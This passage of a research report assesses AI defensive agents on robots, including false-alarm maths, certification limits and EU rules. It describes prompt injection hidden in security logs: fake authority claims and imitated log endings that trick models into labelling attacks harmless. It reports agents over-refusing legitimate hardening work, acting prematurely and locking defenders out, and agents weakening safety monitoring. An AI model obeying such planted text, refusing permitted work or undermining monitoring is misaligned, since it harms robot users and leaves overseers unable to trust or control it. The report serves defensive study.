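It also shows how valuable a response could be. If a security team needed an hour on average to detect and stop an intruder, with a constant chance of detection throughout the attack, only about one in 200 attacks as long as the fastest run would succeed. The real figure would depend on how well the model could avoid detection, which the test did not measure. AISI has acknowledged that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. It plans tests with active monitoring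 and real-time response, which would fill much of this gap for office networks.

For industrial equipment, the best recent figures also come from attacks without a defender. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial industrial controllers to simulated physical processes. They gave agents based on five families of language models a harmful goal and network access to a controller, but the agents had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change. The agents achieved a lasting physical effect in 75 of 240 runs (31%) and succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process.

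In 98 failed runs, the attacking agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not keep the process in the harmful state long enough. Agents that reached this stage succeeded 64% of the time when they could see detailed information about the process, and 44% when they saw less. Restricting who can read a machine's sensors may therefore protect against physical harm as well as spying. Zhou and colleagues leave testing defences to later work.

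Three other studies from 2026 examine parts of a defender's job:

- **Blocking traffic.** *PocketAgents* (2026) tested agents that could take only one action, blocking a network connection. Six models ran two such agents three times each in a small simulated network, for 36 attempted runs. Every block that an agent applied hit the attacker's connection and no legitimate one. However, the attacker always used the same address, and the analysis excluded runs in which the model gave no usable answer. On a robot, such a run would count as a failed defence.
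- **Cleaning up after a break-in.** *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten simulated cloud systems that an attacker had already entered. The models reliably found problems that had raised an alert, but were much weaker at looking for hidden ones and repairing everything. The Opus defender on the office network failed in a similar way when it changed users' passwords but overlooked the monitoring tools.
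- **Detecting a quiet attacker.** *Baiting AI* (2026) used a real Siemens industrial controller. An attacking program learned to time small, slow changes so that they disrupted the process without alerting AI-based detectors. These detectors were not generative agents, which might have done better. But the experiment shows that an attacker can lengthen the defender's detection time, and so improve its own odds in the race.

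Together these studies support a limited case for defensive agents, which can patch flaws within minutes, block a conspicuous intruder and sometimes keep services running while they do it. None of the tests by other groups involved a robot, so they provide little evidence on whether an agent could do this on a machine that has to keep its balance.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

To find out what a defensive agent adds, researchers would need to attack the same robot under four conditions: with no defence, with layers only, with the agent only, and with both. Alias Robotics tested only the first and last of these. Its result for the humanoid is compatible with at least four explanations, shown here with invented figures for the two missing conditions:

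| Explanation | No defence | Layers only | Agent only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layers do all the work | 79% | 14% | 79% | 14% |
| The agent does all the work | 79% | 79% | 14% | 14% |
| Each blocks the same share of attacks | 79% | 33% | 33% | 14% |
| Either is sufficient alone | 79% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

In the first and last rows, a maker that already has the layers gains nothing by adding an agent. In the second row, the layers are wasted. Defence in depth works as intended only in the third row, where the layers and the agent each stop some attacks that the other lets through.

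The experiment would need only about 300 attacks, 75 for each of its four conditions. That would usually be enough to tell a 33% success rate from a 14% one, where success means the attacker gains control of the motors. Zhou and colleagues completed 240 runs on real controllers in 118 hours of machine time, although a humanoid that falls over would take longer to reset.

Testers independent of the defender's maker should choose the attacks, including some that use flaws unknown to the defender's developers. They should run the attacker on one of the strongest current models and tell it that a defence may be present, so that it has a reason to avoid detection. They should restore the robot to the same state before each run and randomise the order of the conditions. They also need to record how much of its normal work the robot completes, how often it stops unnecessarily and whether it falls.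 The test should include runs without an attack, since robots are not under attack most of the time.

In the simulated networks, much of the defenders' success came from closing flaws before the attacker reached them. It would therefore be worth adding another test condition, in which an agent secures the robot and is removed before the attack begins. If the robot resisted as well as it did with the agent still running, its maker could use the agent in the factory and sell the robot without it.

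## How a defensive agent can fail on a moving machine

A defensive agent that stays on board a robot can stop it without cause, break its software while trying to repair it, or follow instructions that an intruder planted in a log. On office computers, such mistakes usually waste time and money, but on a robot that walks or is worn, they can injure people. Removing the agent after it has secured the robot in the factory prevents it from disturbing the robot at work.

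### Needless stops

Suppose a robot logs 100,000 harmless events a day, such as connections, logins and program starts. If the agent mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack, it intervenes needlessly ten times a day. Let *N* be the number of harmless events a day, *f* the share the agent misjudges, *a* the number of real attacks a day and *d* the share of attacks it detects:

*share of interventions that meet a real attack* = *ad* / (*ad* + *Nf*)

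An agent that judges about 100,000 events a day and wrongly intervenes in one of every 10,000 makes ten needless interventions a day. If somebody attacks the robot once a year and the agent catches every attack, only one intervention in 3,651 responds to a real attack. With an attack every day, the figure is one in 11. To intervene needlessly only once a month, the agent could misjudge no more than one event in three million.

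The effect of ten needless stops a day would depend on the machine. A mower that halts leaves some grass uncut, and the main danger is that its owner gets tired of restarting it and switches the agent off.

Stopping an exoskeleton can endanger its wearer. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) lists falls and "device stoppage" among the risks of exoskeletons for people with paralysed or weakened legs. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* explains that these patients have little ability to recover their balance. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes a trial in which programming errors caused three falls in six days of training. An overhead tether caught the wearers, but a patient at home may have only crutches. Some devices reduce the danger with a "graceful collapse", which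 limits injury when the power fails. The Hypershell exoskeleton helps people who can already walk, so most of its wearers would probably stay upright if it stopped on level ground.

A humanoid on stairs is the hardest case. The emergency program that Sun and colleagues tested brings a G1 to a stand with both feet firmly on the ground, and their monitor covers only a known task and environment, so a monitor trained on a flat floor may be wrong on a staircase. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a robot that stops only if two separate estimates agree that it can do so safely, and otherwise falls with its joints damped. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* describes a similar effect on a legged robot already in use. The emergency stop stiffens the joints but disables control, so the robot may sink to the ground. Sinking may be acceptable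 on a flat floor, but not on a staircase with someone below. If a humanoid could not stop safely during 1% of its working time, ten needless stops a day at random times would cause about 36 falls a year.

The best recent figures on false alarms come from office and cloud systems. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network with about 420,000 events a day. Conventional filters detected 39 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. When Google's Gemini 4 reviewed the alerts, false alarms fell to 3.3 a day, but the model dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller model did the same for 17. On a robot, a filter like this would reduce needless stops but miss more attacks.

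Canale got better results by improving the filters and having fixed rules send the riskiest alerts directly to people. In three simulated periods, Gemini 4 then dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its judgement, with 5.8 false alarms a day. In three new periods, it dismissed four of 23. The whole system detected only 17% of attacks of a kind its designer had not used to tune it, which gives little reason to expect such agents to catch unexpected attacks.

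Agents with permission to act also tend to act too soon. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on simulated break-ins, where they could isolate computers, block domains or reset accounts. Every episode contained a real attack, and the models identified it correctly whenever they acted. Yet they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes, and checked trusted evidence about the target before at most about half of their actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest mistakes, partly because it waited until about step 11 of 15 to act, whereas GPT-5.2 acted at step 4. But Sonnet took no protective action in more than a third of episodes. Newer models may judge better, but gathering evidence will still take time.

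Nobody knows how these error rates would change on a walking robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* found no intrusion-detection dataset for four-legged robots, whose network traffic changes with their gait, load and terrain. When a four-legged robot reaches a staircase, an agent trained on wheeled robots might mistake the burst of messages for an attack.

### Repairs that break the robot

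A correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful repair. Suppose an agent sees an unfamiliar program publishing movement commands and blocks it, but the program is a new balance controller from last night's update. If the interruption lasted one second, the G1 would miss 50 balance corrections. Replacing a key can cause the same kind of interruption if one program starts using the new key before another has received it.

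No published trial has measured how often an agent's repairs disturb a robot's movement. On ordinary computers, defensive agents often disrupt the machines they protect. In the 2025 matches between AI agents, 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available. In the April 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one agent locked the defender out of its own computer.

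An agent may also leave a repair unfinished because its language model refuses part of the work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), language models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, apparently because such work resembles hacking. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent on a robot might close one of two open services, fail to close the other and report that it had finished. The paper inferred this risk from tests with human users and did not observe it in a working agent. Telling the model that it has permission may even increase refusals, and attackers can choose models that do not refuse.

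A designer can make the robot automatically undo each change the agent makes unless every control program still receives its messages on time. This protects the software, but a humanoid can fall before it has restored the old settings. Waiting to make changes until the robot is in its charger is safer, but an attacker who needs only minutes may finish long before the shift ends. During the wait, the agent could close the affected outside connection if the robot doesn't need it to move safely.

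### Hidden instructions and false evidence

Ordinary software keeps data separate from the instructions it runs. Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that this separation breaks down in an agent built on a language model, because its instructions and the material it examines both arrive as text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the material. This is another form of the prompt injection that Qu, Xu and Xiao used against the G1's own AI model.

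Defensive agents are especially exposed because their job is to read what attackers leave behind. A stranger may be able to choose the name of a Bluetooth device the robot detects, the username in a failed login or the contents of a network message. The robot records the attempt even if it refuses the connection, and the agent then reads the stranger's text.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on security logs with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They added different kinds of text to records of attacks and asked the model to label each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The table compares the model without protection and with the defence that worked best on average. That defence marked log entries as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

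| Text hidden in the log | Attack labelled harmless | Misleading summary | Advice to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of the log's end and a verdict | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |

A fourth kind, made to look like encoded text, never worked. Across all four, the average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. No defence was best in every case. Simply marking the entries as untrusted cut the success rate of false authority claims on labels to 15%, less than half the rate under the defence in the table.

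Stronger models resist crude instructions better, but a plausible story can still mislead them. Canale let an attacking model write excuses for its own activity, such as an authorised emergency repair, and try again after each failure. Gemini 4 accepted an excuse in 17% of the cases it had not already dismissed, always on the first of up to four attempts. The smaller model did so in 56% within eight attempts. Barnes found the same pattern. Text that fitted the situation steered the four models in 15% to 25% of episodes, while obvious instructions steered them in at most 7%. This matters for robots because an on-board agent will often have to use a small model.

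Training a model to resist hidden instructions can make it much less useful as an agent. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained this way failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% before. A designer who tested only whether the model resists hidden instructions would miss these failures.

Filters and training also do little against false evidence that contains no instructions. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) planted fake results and decoy pages in hacking exercises for AI agents. Agents that still solved the exercise typically needed 20 more turns, and some agents followed the decoys or submitted a false answer. These agents were attacking, but a defending agent has the same weakness. A forged log entry recording a fix could lead it to end an investigation, and even if it recognised the forgery, it would have lost time.

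Robot telemetry, the measurements a robot reports about itself, can be forged too. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, researchers altered ROS 2 messages before SROS2 could protect them. They made a robot perform unauthorised actions in all 100 trials with SROS2 and all 100 without it, while the operator's display showed normal work. Four detectors that checked the forged data missed between 87% and 100% of the attacks. A defensive agent that relied on the same data would have little reason to suspect an attack, so it would need at least one independent sensor.

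False evidence can also cause the agent to harm the robot. An intruder who cannot reach a humanoid's motor commands might forge signs of an attack and wait for the agent to stop the robot on the stairs. Barnes expects attackers to provoke false alarms in this way. Making the agent react faster does not prevent this attack and may make it easier.

### Access to a whole fleet

An agent that can change keys and install firmware on every robot is the most valuable target in the fleet, because an attacker who controls it doesn't need to find another flaw. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that such an agent is "itself attack surface". In his G1 example, an intruder who could trigger or alter the replacement of the fleet's shared keys might lock every owner out at once.

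Robot makers have a financial reason to choose one central agent, which was far cheaper than separate agents in the April 2026 study. Separate agents limit what one stolen login can do, but an infection could pass between them if they accept messages from each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such an infection could spread faster than people can respond, with no central server to shut down. Its suggested remedies include cancelling the agents' credentials, stopping them from forwarding messages automatically and rebuilding their stored memory from clean copies. A fleet operator needs a way to take these steps without relying on the agents.

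Running the same model on every robot adds a common-cause failure, because identical models can give identical answers to the same text. When Canale repeated a run with the smaller model, it gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. If a hidden instruction had an independent 12% chance of misleading each agent, it would mislead about 32 of the 267 lawnmowers that CAI found. But if the agents all respond alike, an attacker could buy one mower, try different texts until one worked, and send that text to all the others. Gemini 4's answers did vary between runs, which makes an attack less predictable but the defence harder to test.

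Using two models from different developers would help if they made different mistakes, though the same convincing false account might mislead both. Giving each robot its own keys and keeping the maker's signing key away from the agents is more reliable. A maker can also release changes to a few robots first and require two people to approve anything that affects the whole fleet. These steps delay the response for the other robots, so their local defences have to protect them until it arrives.

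Wide permissions are risky even without an attacker. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Limiting what the agent may do

The strictest limit is to let the agent read and warn but change nothing. A misled agent can then cause harm only by misinforming a person or staying silent, but every response has to wait for somebody to read the warning. For industrial systems, CISA and its partner agencies recommend an arrangement that suits this limit, in which the equipment sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent access back in.

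Canale's simulation, which compared automatic containment of attacks with human review of every alert, gives an idea of this drawback. The last two rows of the table below are rough estimates that apply the earlier race calculation for a three-step attack to the simulation's response times.

| | Automatic | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained eventually | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
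| Alerts for people to review each day | 6 | 76 |
| Contained in time if each step takes 10 minutes | About 14 | About 15 |
| Contained in time if each step takes 1 minute | About 3 | About 2 |

Automatic containment loses its advantage against the slower attacker because it deals with fewer attacks. Both approaches are usually too late against the faster attacker. Two of the 16 actions that automatic containment takes each day also hit harmless activity. To be worth the risk, an agent on a robot would have to respond within about a minute, which it can do only with actions that somebody approved in advance.

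*PocketAgents* shows how to enforce such a list. The agent can search a limited set of records but has no direct control over the network. It submits a report in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries out the requested action only if it is on the list. Hidden instructions could still lead the agent to block the wrong connection, but not to install firmware. The software does not yet check that the action's target appears in the evidence before acting, although the researchers plan to add this. The fixed format can also prevent a defence. In one series of 18 trials, the software rejected four reports as malformed and took no action in response. A robot would need a fallback for these cases, such as a simple rule that refuses new connections.

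The list for a robot should contain actions whose physical effects are also reversible. A computer can restore a blocked balance message within a second, but it cannot undo a fall caused by the block. Suitable actions might include refusing new Bluetooth connections, closing a maintenance service and lowering the top speed, each for a few minutes unless a person extends it. If ten false alarms a day each slowed the robot for five minutes, it would run slowly for 50 minutes a day, or about 3.5% of the time, which most owners could tolerate. An exoskeleton may need a different list, because even a change of speed can throw its wearer off balance.

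Actions on the list need not take extra time, but the agent cannot invent a response to an attack its designers did not foresee. It can still recognise an unfamiliar attack and choose the best permitted action, which a fixed rule may fail to do. An attacker who knows the list will look for attacks it does not cover.

Everything else, including new keys, patches and fleet-wide changes, would need human approval. Approval can take minutes in a staffed control room, but in a household it may not come until the next morning. It also offers little protection if people stop reading the requests, which is likely when nearly all of them are false alarms. The person approving a request may also see only the agent's summary, which was the output that hidden text corrupted most often in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing where each piece of information came from and requiring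 the model to cite the log fields behind any "harmless" verdict.

The last limit is a safety function that the agent cannot change or switch off. The agent can request a stop, but the safety controller controls when and how the robot stops, and a runtime monitor checks the agent's movement commands like any others. If a humanoid is on stairs, the controller might let it reach the landing first. This delays the stop by several seconds, and an intruder may still have some control during that time, but only within the monitor's limits. The agent can still do other work, such as closing a connection, without delay. An intruder who completely fools the agent can slow the robot or cut it off from its owner, but cannot use the agent to override the limits on the robot's motors.

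## Whether a defensive agent can be verified and certified

A short list of permitted actions limits the damage a defensive agent can do, but the robot's maker still has to convince regulators and buyers that the robot is safe with the agent installed. They will want to know whether the agent stops attacks, whether it could ever hurt somebody, and whether either answer could change after a model update. Tests can measure how often an agent stops a particular attacker. Showing that the agent never causes harm is much harder, because even a rare mistake matters on a machine that works next to people for years.

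### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose testers run the agent *n* times and it never causes harm. If the runs are independent and each has the same small probability *p* of harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The same calculation works for hours of operation. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to meet performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Testers who want to show that an agent meets this limit need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one robot. Testing many robots at once shortens the wait:

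| Robots tested at once | To show fewer than one failure in a million hours | To show fewer than one in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 3.4 years | 3,420 years |
| 1,000 | 125 days | 342 years |
| 10,000 | 12.5 days | 34 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. The last column uses a limit common for critical equipment on airliners. Robots may need a similar limit, because at one dangerous failure per million hours, a fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would have almost one dangerous failure daily.

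In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. They would wait over a million years if they tested one copy and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could remove bugs one by one and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

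Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion. If a system has run without failure for a time *t*₀, and nobody knows anything else about it, then:

*probability of running for a further time t without failure* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An engineer who needs a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must therefore have good reasons, before the test begins, to believe the system is that reliable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by testing.

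### Testing in simulation

A defensive agent acts only occasionally, which makes testing easier. If it intervenes ten times a day, one harmful action in a million hours is one in about 417,000 interventions. To verify that rate, testers would need 1.25 million trials without a harmful action, which 100 simulators could finish in about nine days at a minute per trial. Butler and Finelli allowed for this exception when a system receives few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly.

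The result is then only as reliable as the simulator. Eighteen years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the main doubt had moved to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. If the simulator doesn't model how a humanoid slips on a worn stair, none of the 1.25 million trials will test for it.

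### Why an attacker breaks the bound

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that the test inputs resemble those the agent will meet later, but an attacker looks for inputs that the testers didn't try. Suppose one log entry in a billion would make the agent stop the robot needlessly. A test with three million random entries would have a 99.7% chance of missing this weakness. An attacker who finds it by trial and error on one robot can use it against the whole fleet. If the agent responds consistently, its failure rate under attack is then close to 100%, although the test gave a bound of one in a million.

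Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. However rarely such a fault appears by chance, it matters as much as any other to an attacker who can trigger it at will.

Testers can replace random inputs with attacks by a strong offensive agent. If that agent fails in 75 independent attempts, its success rate against this defence is probably below 4%. This figure applies only to that attacker, with its model, tools and time limit, and a stronger one may succeed much more often. The paper on the July 2026 trial of the Robot Immune System does not give the number of runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate this bound for it.

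### Why a new model restarts the count

A bad repair can introduce a fault of any severity into a program, but Littlewood and Strigini note that most methods for predicting reliability assume that repairs work. To regain confidence after a repair, engineers have to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure.

Replacing an agent's language model changes far more than a typical repair does, and the new version may respond differently to inputs the old one handled well. The record of earlier versions is only weak evidence that the new one is safe. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine safe versions of an agent, the chance that the tenth is safe is about 91%, far below the confidence a safety function needs.

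A supplier that replaces its model every three months would never complete the 125-day test on 1,000 robots. The maker could instead freeze the model, which would preserve the evidence that the agent is harmless. But attackers would keep getting better models, so the evidence that the agent stops attacks would go out of date.

Freezing the model may not keep the agent's behaviour constant, because an agent that learns a robot's normal traffic may judge the same event differently a month later.

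### What engineers can verify instead

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by proving something about the limits around the agent. For a robot with a fixed list of permitted actions, the requirement might be:

*in every state the robot is allowed to be in, every permitted action leaves it in a state from which the safety controller can still bring it to safety*

Because the statement does not refer to the language model, a proof of it would hold whether the agent is right, mistaken or controlled by an intruder, and would still hold after an update. But an agent that never did anything would also satisfy the statement, so the proof would not show whether the agent stops attacks.

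Actions that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Refusing new connections is usually harmless, but if the operator's link drops while the agent is doing this, the operator cannot reconnect to stop the robot. Six actions that the agent can switch on or off give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If the robot also has four modes, such as standing, walking, climbing stairs and charging, engineers have 256 cases to analyse. They also need to limit how often the agent can switch, since rapidly changing the speed limit could unbalance a robot that is safe at either limit.

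Ordinary software then has to enforce the list of permitted actions, as in *PocketAgents*. Another method is to give the agent a separate capability, like those of the seL4 kernel, for each permitted action. Mostafavi lists this method among the defences for AI agents.

Patches need a separate check, because each one changes the program itself. Suppose a Wi-Fi program fails when it receives a network name longer than 32 bytes, the longest the Wi-Fi standard allows. The patch should satisfy two conditions:

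- For every name of up to 32 bytes, the new program does exactly what the old one did.
- For every longer name, the new program rejects the message and changes nothing else.

A proof of both would show that the patch closes this flaw without changing the program's normal results. A robot's patch would still need physical tests and the maker's signature. Such proofs are practical for small changes like this one, but much harder for a change to a balance program, because nobody can describe its correct behaviour so briefly.

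Anthropic and Theorem's 2026 proofs for open-source libraries came close to this, since Claude both repaired bugs and proved that the test programs would not crash. A checked proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than an AI judge's approval of a patch, though it usually doesn't show that the repaired code gives correct results.

### A safety case for the agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a defensive agent, the argument can combine a complicated program that nobody can prove correct with a simple monitor that may well be perfect. An unsafe action gets through only if the agent requests one and the monitor has a flaw. Let *p* be the probability that an intervention is unsafe, and *q* the probability that the monitor contains any flaw at all. If the two are independent:

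*risk per intervention* ≤ *p* × *q*

If one intervention in 1,000 is unsafe and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is flawed, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000. An attacker who controls the agent can make every request unsafe, which raises the bound to 1%. The bound then depends only on the chance that the monitor is flawed, so training the agent better does not lower it.

Littlewood and Strigini favour estimating the probability that a program is perfect, because proofs and careful development are evidence of perfection rather than of a particular failure rate. But they found that nobody was collecting data on how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. Without such data, the 1% in this example is a judgement, and the engineers should present it as one.

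The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies lists much of the other evidence that a case for certifying a defensive agent would need, although it covers industrial AI in general. It advises operators to test an AI system on separate equipment, then with real hardware, and only then in production. It also advises them to compare the expected false alarms with the number of real events, and to set a threshold at which the equipment reverts to non-AI control. The agencies also want logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other programs, and safety procedures that cover the AI's own failures.

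The same guidance warns that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical equipment, that auditors may be unable to trace its decisions, and that existing AI standards are mostly designed for office systems. A safety case built on a fixed list and a simple monitor avoids some of these difficulties, because an auditor can check that the monitor handled a request correctly without knowing why the agent made it.

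### The rules and their dates

European law will soon require robot makers to provide evidence of both security and safety, but under separate rules:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including their software | From 20 January 2027 |
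| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machines | AI that performs a safety function | To enter the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety of industrial robots | Voluntary standard, published in 2025 |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software with a data connection. It also covers cloud services that let owners control a smart-home device remotely, so it should apply to services like those behind the Shark vacuums. Makers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The European Union has scheduled a review of the Act for December 2030.

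Since September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Mayoral-Vilches points out that a flaw found only by researchers does not trigger this duty. The 38 flaws from March 2026 would therefore have required a report only if there was evidence that attackers were using them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, identifies two provisions that matter for security: machines must be protected against corruption of their software and data, and their control systems must be safe and reliable. Because the planned European standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, was running late, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation*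 (2026) asked the European Commission in January to postpone the security provisions to December 2027. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the date for the regulation as a whole.

EUROGIP also explains that until July 2026, a machine with AI in a safety function faced both the Machinery Regulation and the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act. A new law moves those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write the details.

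Whether these requirements will cover a defensive agent depends partly on how its provider describes it. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A provider could describe its agent as protecting only data and networks, and might then avoid the stricter rules, even though the agent could make a humanoid fall by blocking the wrong message. Regulators would do better to look at what the agent can change on the robot.

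In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first full revision since 2011. The new edition describes the required safety functions in more detail and addresses cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety. It does not cover household machines, such as the lawnmower and the window cleaner, and was not written for robots that have to keep their balance.

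### Fast patches and slow approval

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to repair security flaws "without delay", but safety rules make them cautious about changing software. Under the Machinery Regulation, according to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a change that the original maker did not foresee can require a full new safety assessment if it creates a hazard or increases a risk. Whoever makes such a change takes on the original maker's legal duties. A security company whose agent rewrote part of a robot's balance program could therefore become responsible for the whole machine.

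If the assessment takes two months, the robot remains vulnerable for two months or runs software that nobody has approved. An agent that writes patches in minutes cannot shorten that wait, because most of the time goes into testing the machine.

Makers can reduce the conflict when they design the robot. If the Wi-Fi program runs in its own compartment and cannot affect the motors or their timing, they can patch it without retesting the safety functions. They can also plan for certain kinds of update in the original assessment, since the rule Nemko describes concerns unforeseen changes. For flaws in the motor software, the agent can apply a temporary measure from its permitted list, such as closing a connection, while people test the permanent fix.

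### The proposal for continuous certification

In *Certifying Ghosts*, his July 2026 paper, Mayoral-Vilches argues that faster approval would not be enough, because a one-time certificate loses its meaning once AI agents can find flaws on demand. He identifies four assumptions that the Cyber Resilience Act makes without stating them:

| Assumption | What AI agents change, in his view | Can the Act cope? |
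|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | Makers learn of more flaws than they can repair and must set priorities | Yes |
| The flaws known at the time of sale give a fair picture of the product's security later on | An agent can find a hidden flaw a week later for around $100 per attempt | No |
| Exploitation is rare enough to notice | Constant automated attacks make it unclear what to report | No |
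| Repairs keep pace with discovery | Attackers exploit a flaw before the update arrives | No |

The second assumption matters most for certificates. A robot can pass its assessment in May and be easy to hack in June, even though nobody has changed its software. The Act requires a new assessment when the product changes substantially, but not when attackers' tools improve.

Mayoral-Vilches wants regulators to define how capable an attacker a product must withstand, and to update that definition regularly. A major advance in attack tools would trigger a new assessment. He also proposes that a certificate should show that a product is under continuous defence, rather than record its security at one point in time. An agent supervised by people would keep attacking the robot with current methods, work out which flaws are exploitable and help to repair them.

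The best evidence for his diagnosis comes from Anthropic's tests on logic bugs, in which a newer model found most of the bugs that a model about a year older had missed in the same code. The time-to-exploit data support the diagnosis less well, because most of the fall in exploit times came before AI agents.

The Act is also less static than his description of the certificate suggests. As he acknowledges, makers must keep their risk assessments up to date, test regularly and supply repairs throughout the support period. A flaw that an agent finds in June becomes a known flaw that the maker has to deal with. EU product law also applies to each unit sold, not just the first of its kind, so a maker could not keep selling new robots with a flaw that has become known since the original assessment. A narrower gap remains, because a maker that tests with weak tools will know of few flaws and so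 have little to repair. Regularly updating the definition of the attacker would help to close this gap.

His trial compared the Robot Immune System with an unprotected humanoid and lawnmower. The paper calls these two robots "conformant", but both had published, exploitable flaws, and robots in that condition should fail the Act's requirements once these apply in December 2027. A properly enforced law would keep them off the market, so the trial does not show that compliant products are insecure.

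Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest, since his company sells the kind of agent that his proposal would make a condition of certification. He argues that small manufacturers could afford such an agent because a modest model can run on their own equipment. However, that model, alias2-mini, failed to protect the more complex office network in his own team's experiments.

The certifying agent would need certification too. Mayoral-Vilches leaves the question of how to assure its security to other researchers. If the agent finds no flaws, the robot may be secure, or the agent may be too weak to find any. If the same model writes the patches and checks them, it may overlook the same mistake both times. Each new version of the agent would also need its own evidence, so a regulator who used the agent to certify software that keeps changing would have the same problem with the agent itself.

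A subscription can also end, and if the company behind the agent closed down, thousands of working robots could lose their certification on the same day. If the robots stopped automatically when they lost certification, an attacker could halt a whole fleet by forging a cancellation.

Regulators could adopt retesting without requiring an agent on every robot. A public laboratory could buy a few robots of each model, attack them every few months with one of the strongest available agents, and require the maker to fix any flaws found. People can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, so the laboratory would not have to trust the agent's judgement, and a mistake would damage only a test robot. Even if the agent found nothing, the laboratory would have to repeat the test whenever a much stronger AI model appeared.
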